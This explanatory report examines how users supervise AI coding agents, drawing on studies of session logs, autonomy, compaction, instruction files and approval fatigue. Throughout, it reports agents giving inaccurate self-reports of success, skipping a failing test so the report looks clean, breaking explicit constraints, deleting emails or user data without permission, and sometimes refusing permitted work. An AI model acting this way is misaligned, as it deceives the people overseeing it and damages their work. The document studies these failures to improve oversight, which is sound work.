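| Collaborative | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 | 5.5 min |
| Vibe coding | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 | 10.7 min |

Vibe coding has a higher survival rate than collaborative work and about three times as many security flaws per line. Users may keep more of the code because it suits them better, or because they examine it less. The flaws make the second explanation more plausible and show why high survival is poor evidence of quality. Pushback is about equally frequent in all three modes, so its frequency doesn't reflect the difference in security.

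The flaw counts come from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. It can flag code that no attacker could exploit, and one rule about build scripts accounts for a third of the findings. Developers also chose which mode to work in, so the modes may differ in their projects and people as well as in how much of the code the agent wrote.

The table's last column comes closest to a direct measure of the user's time, but it leaves out idle periods of more than two minutes, when a user may be reading the agent's code, and any coding she does before or after the session. Baumann and colleagues also count the characters that users type for each saved line, as a measure of mental effort. Vibe coding takes more effort than the other modes by this measure too, though typing is only one part of supervision.

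The collection contains logs from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire and published the logs with their code. The 589 users are therefore early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The collection doesn't cover code inside large companies. It also lacks sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent did, because the tool saves a log only along with code. The average success rating is 73.2, but it would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned in this way and scored zero.

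In the April 2026 version of SWE-chat, 44.3% of agent-written code survived, compared with 59.4% in the later version. The rise may reflect better agents, but the number of projects more than tripled between the versions and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two versions cover different groups of users and tools.

### Why the clarification figures differ

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, particularly on complex tasks. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, by contrast, users interrupt in 4.5% of turns and the agent asks for clarification in about 3%. Baumann and colleagues call it surprising that the agent stops so rarely.

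The most likely explanation is that the definitions differ. SWE-chat appears to count a clarification request only when the agent uses a tool that shows the user a question and a set of possible answers. The logs contain 8,601 uses of this tool for about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8 per hundred, which is close to the reported rate. Counting tool uses would miss questions that the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of its turn, such as "Should I delete the old table?" Anthropic had Claude read the session and judge why the agent stopped, so its figures probably include such questions.

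The samples also differ. Anthropic used 500,000 sessions from the general population of Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026, while SWE-chat covers a few hundred open-source developers between January and September 2026. Developers who write precise requests leave the agent less to ask about. The kind of work matters too. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in only 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested.

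Interruptions are easier to compare, because both studies can count them directly from the logs. The rates were 5% to 9% in one study and 3.5% to 5.2% in the other, which is reasonably close for such different groups. But some interruptions are part of an orderly process. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent had just finished a plan, and the user redirected it before it changed any code.

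### The dispute over how much autonomy agents have

Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than they exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Baumann and colleagues conclude that autonomy is growing faster than oversight.

Anthropic's case relies partly on the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving existing models more autonomy. But users may also have been attempting larger tasks, and the product was changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Longer turns are evidence of unused ability only if the results stayed good, which Anthropic could check only roughly and only for its own employees.

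Baumann and colleagues point to the growth of vibe coding, which rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Agents rarely ask questions, users correct them constantly, and the code has more security flaws when the agent writes nearly all of it. However, the rates of interruption, pushback and clarification stayed fairly stable over the same period, so the logs show no general decline in oversight. The security findings are better evidence for their concern about oversight, because they suggest that users' corrections miss some important faults.

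The two conclusions are compatible. An agent may work for hours on a task with complete instructions but still go wrong on an ordinary request that leaves out a detail it should have asked about. The studies also cover different periods. Anthropic's measures end when the agent stops, whereas most corrections in SWE-chat come afterwards. By Anthropic's measures, an agent that runs for 40 minutes without interruption is highly autonomous even if the user then rejects everything it did.

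Logs alone are not enough to settle the dispute, because users grant freedom where they already expect the agent to succeed. A better test would randomly vary the agent's freedom and compare the quality of the accepted work and the time people spent supervising. The answer matters for rules on human oversight. Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, saying this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

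### What turn length and METR's time horizon measure

Anthropic also compared its longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. Task length is the time human experts take. A 50% horizon of five hours therefore means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert five hours. The agent may need much less time.

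Horizons have grown quickly since then. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the 50% horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A horizon supplies two of the five quantities in the break-even rule, D (27 hours) and p (0.5), but s, r and c are still unknown. If specifying such a task takes an hour and each correction takes half an hour, delegating it saves time only when each review takes less than about 12 hours and 45 minutes. Delegating could therefore save time with one agent but not with another that has the same horizon, if the second agent's work were much harder to check. In METR's tests, nobody has to review the work to find out which attempts failed.

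Many real tasks also have no answer that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Such work needs the most human judgement in review, and METR's headline time horizon doesn't cover it.

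The horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to 27 hours, that factor would give a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

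Equal multiples on the scale don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Turn length measures how long the agent runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, but a short turn may end in a finished task, a question or a failure. A faster model shortens its turns without changing what the user has to do. A long turn takes a lot of the user's time if they watch all of it, but almost none if they leave it to run. The neglect time that Olsen and Goodrich defined for robots would be more informative, because it ends when the robot stops being effective. Logs record when an agent stopped running, but someone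 would have to examine its work to find out when it stopped being effective.

### Failures that users never flag

Pushback measures only the faults that users notice and mention. A user's pushback rate is 20% if 40% of the agent's results are faulty and she reports half of those faults, but it is also 20% if 25% are faulty and she reports 80% of them. A falling rate may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that the user has become less careful.

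In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how many failures go unreported. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to publish in return for free access to ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 63% of the conversations involved a failure. Of those failures, 79% drew no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed.

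In the most common pattern, the user left abruptly without explanation. In other frequent patterns, the AI gave a plausible answer to a slightly different question, or gave a wrong answer that the user accepted because it sounded confident. Counting only complaints and corrections would miss all of these.

The 79% figure is a poor estimate for coding agents. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve a chatbot that only produced text. In 63% of them, the user sent a single message, so they had no later message in which to complain. Among conversations with several messages, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%. Of the ten largest subject areas, software development also had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because developers can run the code and see that it doesn't work. AI models assigned the labels, and they may have marked a failure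 where the user was satisfied.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the study's design made the invisibility almost inevitable, because all 2,000 requests came from single-message conversations and the original users never saw the new answers.

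There is some direct evidence of hidden failures in agent logs. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A user who believes such a report has no reason to push back, so the session looks smooth in the log.

### How users' expertise affects the record

Records of the same agent can also differ greatly from user to user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce.

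In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. The agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. After adjustment for factors such as the kind of task, its value and the user's occupation, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to about 40% more actions and 60% more output per prompt.

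Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic counts a success as verified when there is firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, saved work or explicit confirmation from the user. The adjusted results were:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

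Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to supervise the agent fairly well. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

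The ratings may exaggerate the effect of expertise. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and it judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A user may therefore look more expert because the session went well. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

In this method, a correction raises the user's expertise rating, but pushback is also one of the signs that a session has gone wrong. Both uses are reasonable, because a correction requires a fault in the work and a person able to notice it. In SWE-chat, the most common type of user has a stable goal and keeps making precise corrections to how the agent carries it out. Such users may push back more than novices while getting better results from the same agent, so comparing agents by pushback rate is misleading unless the agents have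 similar users and tasks.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

Researchers can keep the user and the task the same by replacing the person with a program. Baumann and colleagues describe two benchmarks that do this using their dataset, SWE-chat. SWE-Together turns recorded sessions into repeatable tasks, each with a simulated user based on the original session. SWE-INTERACT models its simulated user on SWE-chat and has that user reveal the requirements gradually.

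This setup lets researchers count the corrections each agent needs before it meets the same requirements. They can't make this comparison with real logs, because no two agents receive the same request from the same person in the same state of the project. Repeating a session with one change, such as an agent that asks more questions, would also show whether the change reduces corrections.

The results depend on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one. A real user given a different answer may change her mind, overlook a fault or give up, but the recorded session contains only her reaction to the first agent's work. Potts and Sudhof tested newer models only on single messages because they could not assume that simulated replies would be valid. Converting the number of corrections into supervision burden would also require timings from real people.

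## What users correct, and why corrections must be repeated

A pushback rate shows how often users object to an agent's work, but not what they object to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the objections in 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 projects. About 5,800 of these sessions come from an early version of SWE-chat. The others are chat histories that developers exported with a tool called SpecStory and published with their code. In about 60% of the sessions, the agent worked in a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, it worked in a terminal.

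### How the study found failures

Tang and colleagues count a failure only if the user's later messages reveal it. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each whole session, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. For each failure, which they call an episode, the model had to quote the messages that showed it.

This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them wrong. In some, the model flagged an action that the user had never complained about. In others, it recorded a step as skipped when the step may only have been missing from the log. A second pass by the same model compared each candidate with its quotations and rejected 46% of them. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine. A check of 30 full sessions found that the method had caught most of the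 failures in them.

Episodes are much rarer than pushback, at about 5 per 100 user messages in terminal sessions. Pushback includes changes of mind, a single episode can take several messages to correct, and the second pass removes doubtful cases.

### What users correct

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken explicit constraint | 38.33% | Asked for a minimal change to let one database column be empty, the agent built a full migration workflow |
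| Misread intent | 26.95% | Asked for pagination, the agent made a page that loads more items on scrolling, and the user asked how to reach the next page |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the feature failed with a database error when the user tried it |
| Faulty code | 17.82% | Asked for more tests, the agent wrote one that expected the wrong year |
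| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blamed a failed build on old settings and denied that the files named in the error existed |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Asked why one slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the format of the presentation |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | The agent joined two commands with a symbol that the user's system did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have at least two labels. The slide episode, for example, is labeled both overreach and misread intent, since the user wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

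The password-reset job contains several of these forms. The agent misread the developer's intent when it added a second email service. The function that was never called was faulty code, and the agent's claim that it had finished was an inaccurate self-report. The developer had required the existing tests to pass, so skipping the failing test broke an explicit constraint.

In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the user's intent, the user had left out something important, so a more complete request might have prevented the error. Users have less control over broken constraints, because they have already stated the rule. GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of the episodes with broken constraints to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received.

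Tang and colleagues found about 18 inaccurate self-reports per 100 sessions, far more than the 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions in which Transluce found overstated success. The definitions probably differ, since Tang and colleagues count any claim of completion that the user then contradicts, even if the agent had simply failed to check.

The causes are less certain than the forms. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' agreed labels 72% of the time, and the experts had initially agreed on only 65% of cases. In 27% of episodes, the log showed a failure but not its cause.

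Broken constraints made up 49% of episodes in terminal sessions and 32% in editor sessions, while faulty code made up 8% in terminal sessions and 23% in editor sessions. People often give terminal agents longer and broader jobs, which give the agent more time to break a rule. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the terminal itself may explain little of the difference.

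### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm to the user was extra effort or lost trust. These failures still matter because supervision burden consists largely of that effort. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent destroyed existing user data by changing the settings of a cloud login service, then proposed a change that would have deleted the accounts again.

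These proportions are approximate. The model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and a log may end before the damage appears. Users also prevented some damage by objecting in time, so the low rate of damage is partly due to their supervision.

Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a resolution visible in the log. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% (about 1,376, or 8.5% of all episodes), the user took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. For most of the remaining episodes, it is unclear whether the problem was fixed, because users report failures more often than they confirm that a repair worked.

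The study's design also makes self-correction look rare, because it doesn't count errors that an agent notices and fixes before the user objects. The figures show that users do much of the correcting once they have noticed a problem, but not how often agents catch their own mistakes.

### Constraints that disappear from summaries

A user's correction works only as text in the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. It doesn't change the underlying model. When a long session outgrows this window, the agent replaces the history with a summary and continues from there, a process called compaction.

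Suppose the developer with the web shop tells the agent early on not to add new services. Fifty steps later, the agent writes a summary of its progress that lists the files it has changed and the next step but leaves out the rule. The agent can still continue the job, and the developer discovers the omission only when the agent adds a new service.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an agent that reviewed an email inbox. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the compaction summary omitted the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%).

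Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, but the agent sometimes broke a rule that the user had just repeated.

In wider tests, Wang and colleagues placed a rule in a long history and checked whether it survived compaction. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the rules. This was a hard test, since it used mainly smaller open models and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together. More rules survived in shorter histories, with about 90% kept in one set of tests at a tenth of the usual length.

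Real sessions lose fewer instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 SWE-chat sessions that included compaction and identified 269 constraints that users had given beforehand. The next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
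| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Users are most likely to have to repeat instructions that exist only in the conversation, because the agent can't recover them from the code. It can often work out a missing requirement by reading the half-finished code, but not that the user wanted to approve each database change or that a certain folder was off limits.

The losses can also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the previous one. In one benchmark with three rules against cheating, summaries were missing an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, even though the summary prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. The losses varied widely between models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

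Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of their episodes to lost context. The true share could be higher, because their largest category, failure to follow instructions, includes cases for which they had no more specific explanation. In some of those cases, the agent may no longer have had the instruction in context.

### Early assumptions that the agent builds on

An agent can also retain every instruction and still be misled by its own earlier work. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) reported this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released as a preprint in May 2025. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. For example, a complete instruction might ask for the names of stores with more products than average. In the gradual version, the user first asks for large stores, then says that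 size means the number of products, and later that large means above average.

All 15 models in the paper's tests, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when they received instructions gradually. The paper reports an average drop of 39%, although its overall averages fell from 90% to 65%, a drop of about 28%.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured ability by a score near the top of the ten runs, and inconsistency by the gap between that score and one near the bottom. Ability fell by 15% and inconsistency rose by 112%, so the models could often still do the task, but users could depend on them less.

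The conversations suggest that this happened because models tended to offer a full solution before they had all the requirements, and filled the gaps with guesses. When the missing details arrived, the models patched the earlier answer rather than reconsidering it. The web shop's agent would do the same if it chose a new email service before learning about the existing one, then kept writing code around that choice. Each correction would fix a symptom but leave the original decision in place.

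The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* reports that reducing randomness in the output and repeating instructions made no meaningful difference to reliability. The researchers instead advised users to ask for a summary of all requirements and start a new conversation with it. This takes some effort, because the user has to check that the summary hasn't lost a constraint.

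Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness, as SWE-INTERACT showed for coding agents. In tests of question answering with document search, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the highest-scoring model, GPT-5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points on a standard accuracy score when questions were spread over several turns.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies harm its final answer, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers took completed conversations in which the user gave instructions gradually, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so earlier replies do limited harm overall.

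The harm from gradual instructions is concentrated in a few replies. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which gradual instructions had led to a worse result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some failed conversations would improve just from being run again, but in a check with one of the models, Qwen3-14B, replacing replies helped more than rerunning alone.

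Knowing which reply caused the trouble is therefore useful. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but often succeed when told where the error is. The developer may save a round of correction by telling the agent to reconsider its choice of email service, rather than reporting only that no email arrived. She still has to spend time tracing the problem to that choice.

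Researchers disagree about the remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand. It argues that larger models alone won't close this gap, and proposes a separate component that rewrites users' messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) instead trained small models to answer instructions given gradually as they would answer complete ones. The models then reached 92–100% of their performance on complete instructions. This is evidence that training can remove much of the problem without an extra component, at least for small models on tasks of this kind.

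### Defaults that override preferences

Sometimes the agent has the instruction and has made no wrong assumption, but its default way of working conflicts with what the user wants. Tang and colleagues attribute 2.44% of episodes to such defaults. In one example, the user asked for minimal code and the agent added checks for data that the program had already validated. In another, the agent's knowledge was out of date, so it refused to use an AI model that was available.

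*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied defaults in personal assistants. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users with preferences such as how long replies should be and when the assistant should ask before acting. In one condition, the researchers gave the assistant the correct preference directly, so it had nothing to remember or infer, and it almost always selected the right setting.

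Acting on the setting was harder. For the five most difficult settings, which included short replies and hidden reasoning, only 59% of the assistant's responses followed the preference well. One assistant chose the hidden-reasoning setting, then added a section with three reasons for its answer. A user in this position has to repeat the correction even though the assistant has not forgotten it.

### Sessions that start without the lesson

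A new session usually begins with an empty conversation, so a correction carries over only if it was saved. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of coding agents, found five that keep no memory between tasks, four of which exist mainly for benchmarks. Agents for interactive use, such as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, more often have some form of lasting memory.

Failures tend to follow one another. In Tang and colleagues' data, 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with an episode in the same project also contained one, compared with 33.6% of those that followed a session without one.

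Differences between projects could produce almost exactly the observed pattern, so it doesn't prove that one failure causes the next or that the agent forgot a correction. Some projects are harder, some use weaker agents, and some have users who complain more readily. Suppose half of all projects have an episode in 20% of their sessions, the other half have one in 62%, and no session affects the next. A session with an episode is then more likely to belong to a project with the higher rate, so the following session has an episode 51.8% of the time, compared with 33.5% after a session without one.

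The same kinds of failure also recur. Among neighbouring sessions that both contained episodes, faulty commands were about four times as common after a session with faulty commands as overall. An agent that writes commands for the wrong system will probably do so again on the same computer unless someone records the right system. To measure how much a recorded correction helps, researchers have to compare the same tasks with and without it.

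### Whether instruction files and memory help

Many users write recurring corrections into a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent looks for AGENTS.md when a session starts and adds its contents to the prompt. Some tools also store memories automatically and search them for anything relevant to the current task.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested whether agents act on stored corrections. They took real cases in which a user had corrected a coding agent and built 19 new tasks to which the same preferences applied, such as removing temporary files before finishing. The tasks didn't mention the preferences. Six models attempted them under five conditions:

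| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No stored corrections | 31.6% |
| Corrections found by a memory system, Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with automatic checks | 70.1% |

Writing the rules down reduced violations from about seven in ten to between four and five in ten. Picking out the relevant rules didn't reduce them further, so the length of the list wasn't the only problem. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to apply it. Adding checks during the work helped more, but agents still ignored three in ten preferences. The test has only 29 individual checks, and its designers also built the system that uses automatic checks, so the exact differences need confirmation.

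Automatic memory can fail at an earlier stage, by not finding the correction. In MemPABench, assistants chose the user's preferred setting 49.6% of the time without memory and 59.2% with a memory file that they read in full. With three systems that searched stored conversations, the rate stayed at about 50%. In a sample of retrieved content, these systems returned a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. The searches mostly returned the subject of earlier tasks rather than the user's complaints about how the assistant had handled them.

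The file also led assistants to apply preferences in the wrong setting. One simulated user wanted to deal with personal topics one at a time but wanted related work topics organised together. Most of the models applied the personal preference to both. A stored correction that doesn't state where it applies can therefore make another correction necessary.

Instruction files also make agents more expensive to run. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Files written by a model slightly lowered the success rate and raised the cost by 20–23%. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%.

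The agents generally followed the files. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. Overviews of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

These results are compatible with the low compliance in *TellOnce*, because an instruction to use a particular tool is easier to follow than one to clean up at the end of a long job. They also don't rule out that instruction files reduce supervision. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the code passed its tests, but many standing rules concern how the work is done, and the experiment had no user who would otherwise have had to repeat them. A file that saves even a few minutes of the user's time may be worth the additional computing cost. Gloaguen and colleagues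 recommend including only instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

An agent can also follow a standing rule too faithfully. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file and a set of small programming projects. One rule required them to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a system from processing the same request twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify these keys.

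Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it failed more than half of the hidden tests but reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had written did pass, because it wrote them for the requirement it had added. With a neutral file of the same length, it passed every hidden test, so the rules caused the drop, not the file's length.

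Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps come from four projects, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the case shows why a user who writes a rule also has to say when it applies, remove it when it goes out of date, and check that it doesn't contradict another rule.

### How the failures are changing

Tang and colleagues found that episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, falling by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Better agents are one likely reason, but the mix of sessions also changed. Terminal sessions, which had 5 episodes per 100 user messages compared with 13 in editors, became more common in the later months. This shift alone would have lowered the overall rate.

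Among the remaining episodes, the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach fell, while those of broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports rose. A category's share can rise even when its failures become less frequent. If the total falls from 10 episodes per 100 messages to 5, and broken constraints fall from 3 to 2, their share rises from 30% to 40%.

The evidence of an increase is stronger for broken constraints, whose share rose significantly in both editor and terminal sessions. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own. Some of the overall increase in inaccurate self-reports may therefore come from the growing number of terminal sessions, where they make up a larger share of episodes.

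Tang and colleagues suggest that training may explain the pattern. Developers can automatically reward an agent when its code passes a test, but they find it harder to measure whether it respected a user's wishes or described its work honestly. If so, agents will improve fastest at avoiding the faults that tests catch, and users will spend more of their remaining review time checking whether the agent followed their rules and reported its work truthfully.

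## Why less supervision does not always mean a better agent

Users may intervene or push back less often because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or because they have stopped looking for mistakes or can't see them. This ambiguity is the main objection to judging an agent by how little supervision it receives.

Suppose a clerk uses an agent to enter 200 invoices a month into a company's accounts and corrects the errors she notices. The number of corrections is the number of errors multiplied by the share she notices. The other errors stay in the accounts.

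| | Errors | Share detected | Corrected | Left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Agent B | 40 | 30% | 12 | 28 |
| Agent A after an upgrade | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Agent A with a hurried clerk | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

Agent A mostly gets amounts wrong, so the totals don't match and the clerk has a reason to check. Agent B mostly files invoices under the wrong category, which doesn't affect the totals. She makes 12 corrections a month with either agent, but more than three times as many of B's errors remain uncorrected. In each of the last two rows, her corrections to A's work fall from 12 to 3, in one case because the agent has improved and in the other because she has had less time to check.

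### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists described this problem in factories and cockpits long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the automation improves.

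Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled a plant by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring has to act without this preparation when something unusual has gone wrong.

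Supervision is also difficult when the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator can't follow each decision as it happens, so she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to recover the process. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. The web shop's agent did the opposite when it marked a failing test to be skipped, which left the fault in place but made the test report look clean.

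The comparison with industrial plants has limits. A developer can usually stop an agent and read its code at her own pace, and the code doesn't change while she reads. Coding agents also still make mistakes often enough that she has some to find. The half-hour limit applies better to watching a long run than to reviewing a finished result. As errors become rarer, though, review becomes more like the monitoring Bainbridge described.

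### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers distinguish two ways in which people rely too much on automation. Complacency means monitoring a system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Automation bias means accepting a system's recommendation instead of checking and judging for oneself. It can lead a user to overlook a problem that the system didn't report, as the developer would if she missed the skipped test because the agent's summary left it out. It can also lead a user to follow wrong advice, as she would if the agent identified the wrong file as the source of a fault and she rewrote that file.

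*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on both. Complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. People who use agents are often in this position, since one of the main reasons to delegate is to do other work during the run.

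Complacency can be a sensible use of limited attention rather than laziness. People have good reason to focus where problems seem likely, and a system that has worked many times in a row seems unlikely to fail.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts require the user to respond every time, but a user who answers dozens a day may pay less attention to each one, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic interprets such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

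The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3 requests in 100 are objectionable, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them, but so does a user who receives 10 objectionable requests in 100 and stops only 3. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from a better agent, less attentive users or a different mix of commands.

A better test uses a request that is known to be dangerous. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic classifier, which replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

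Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue explains only part of the result, since about 83% of testers who saw the command early also approved it.

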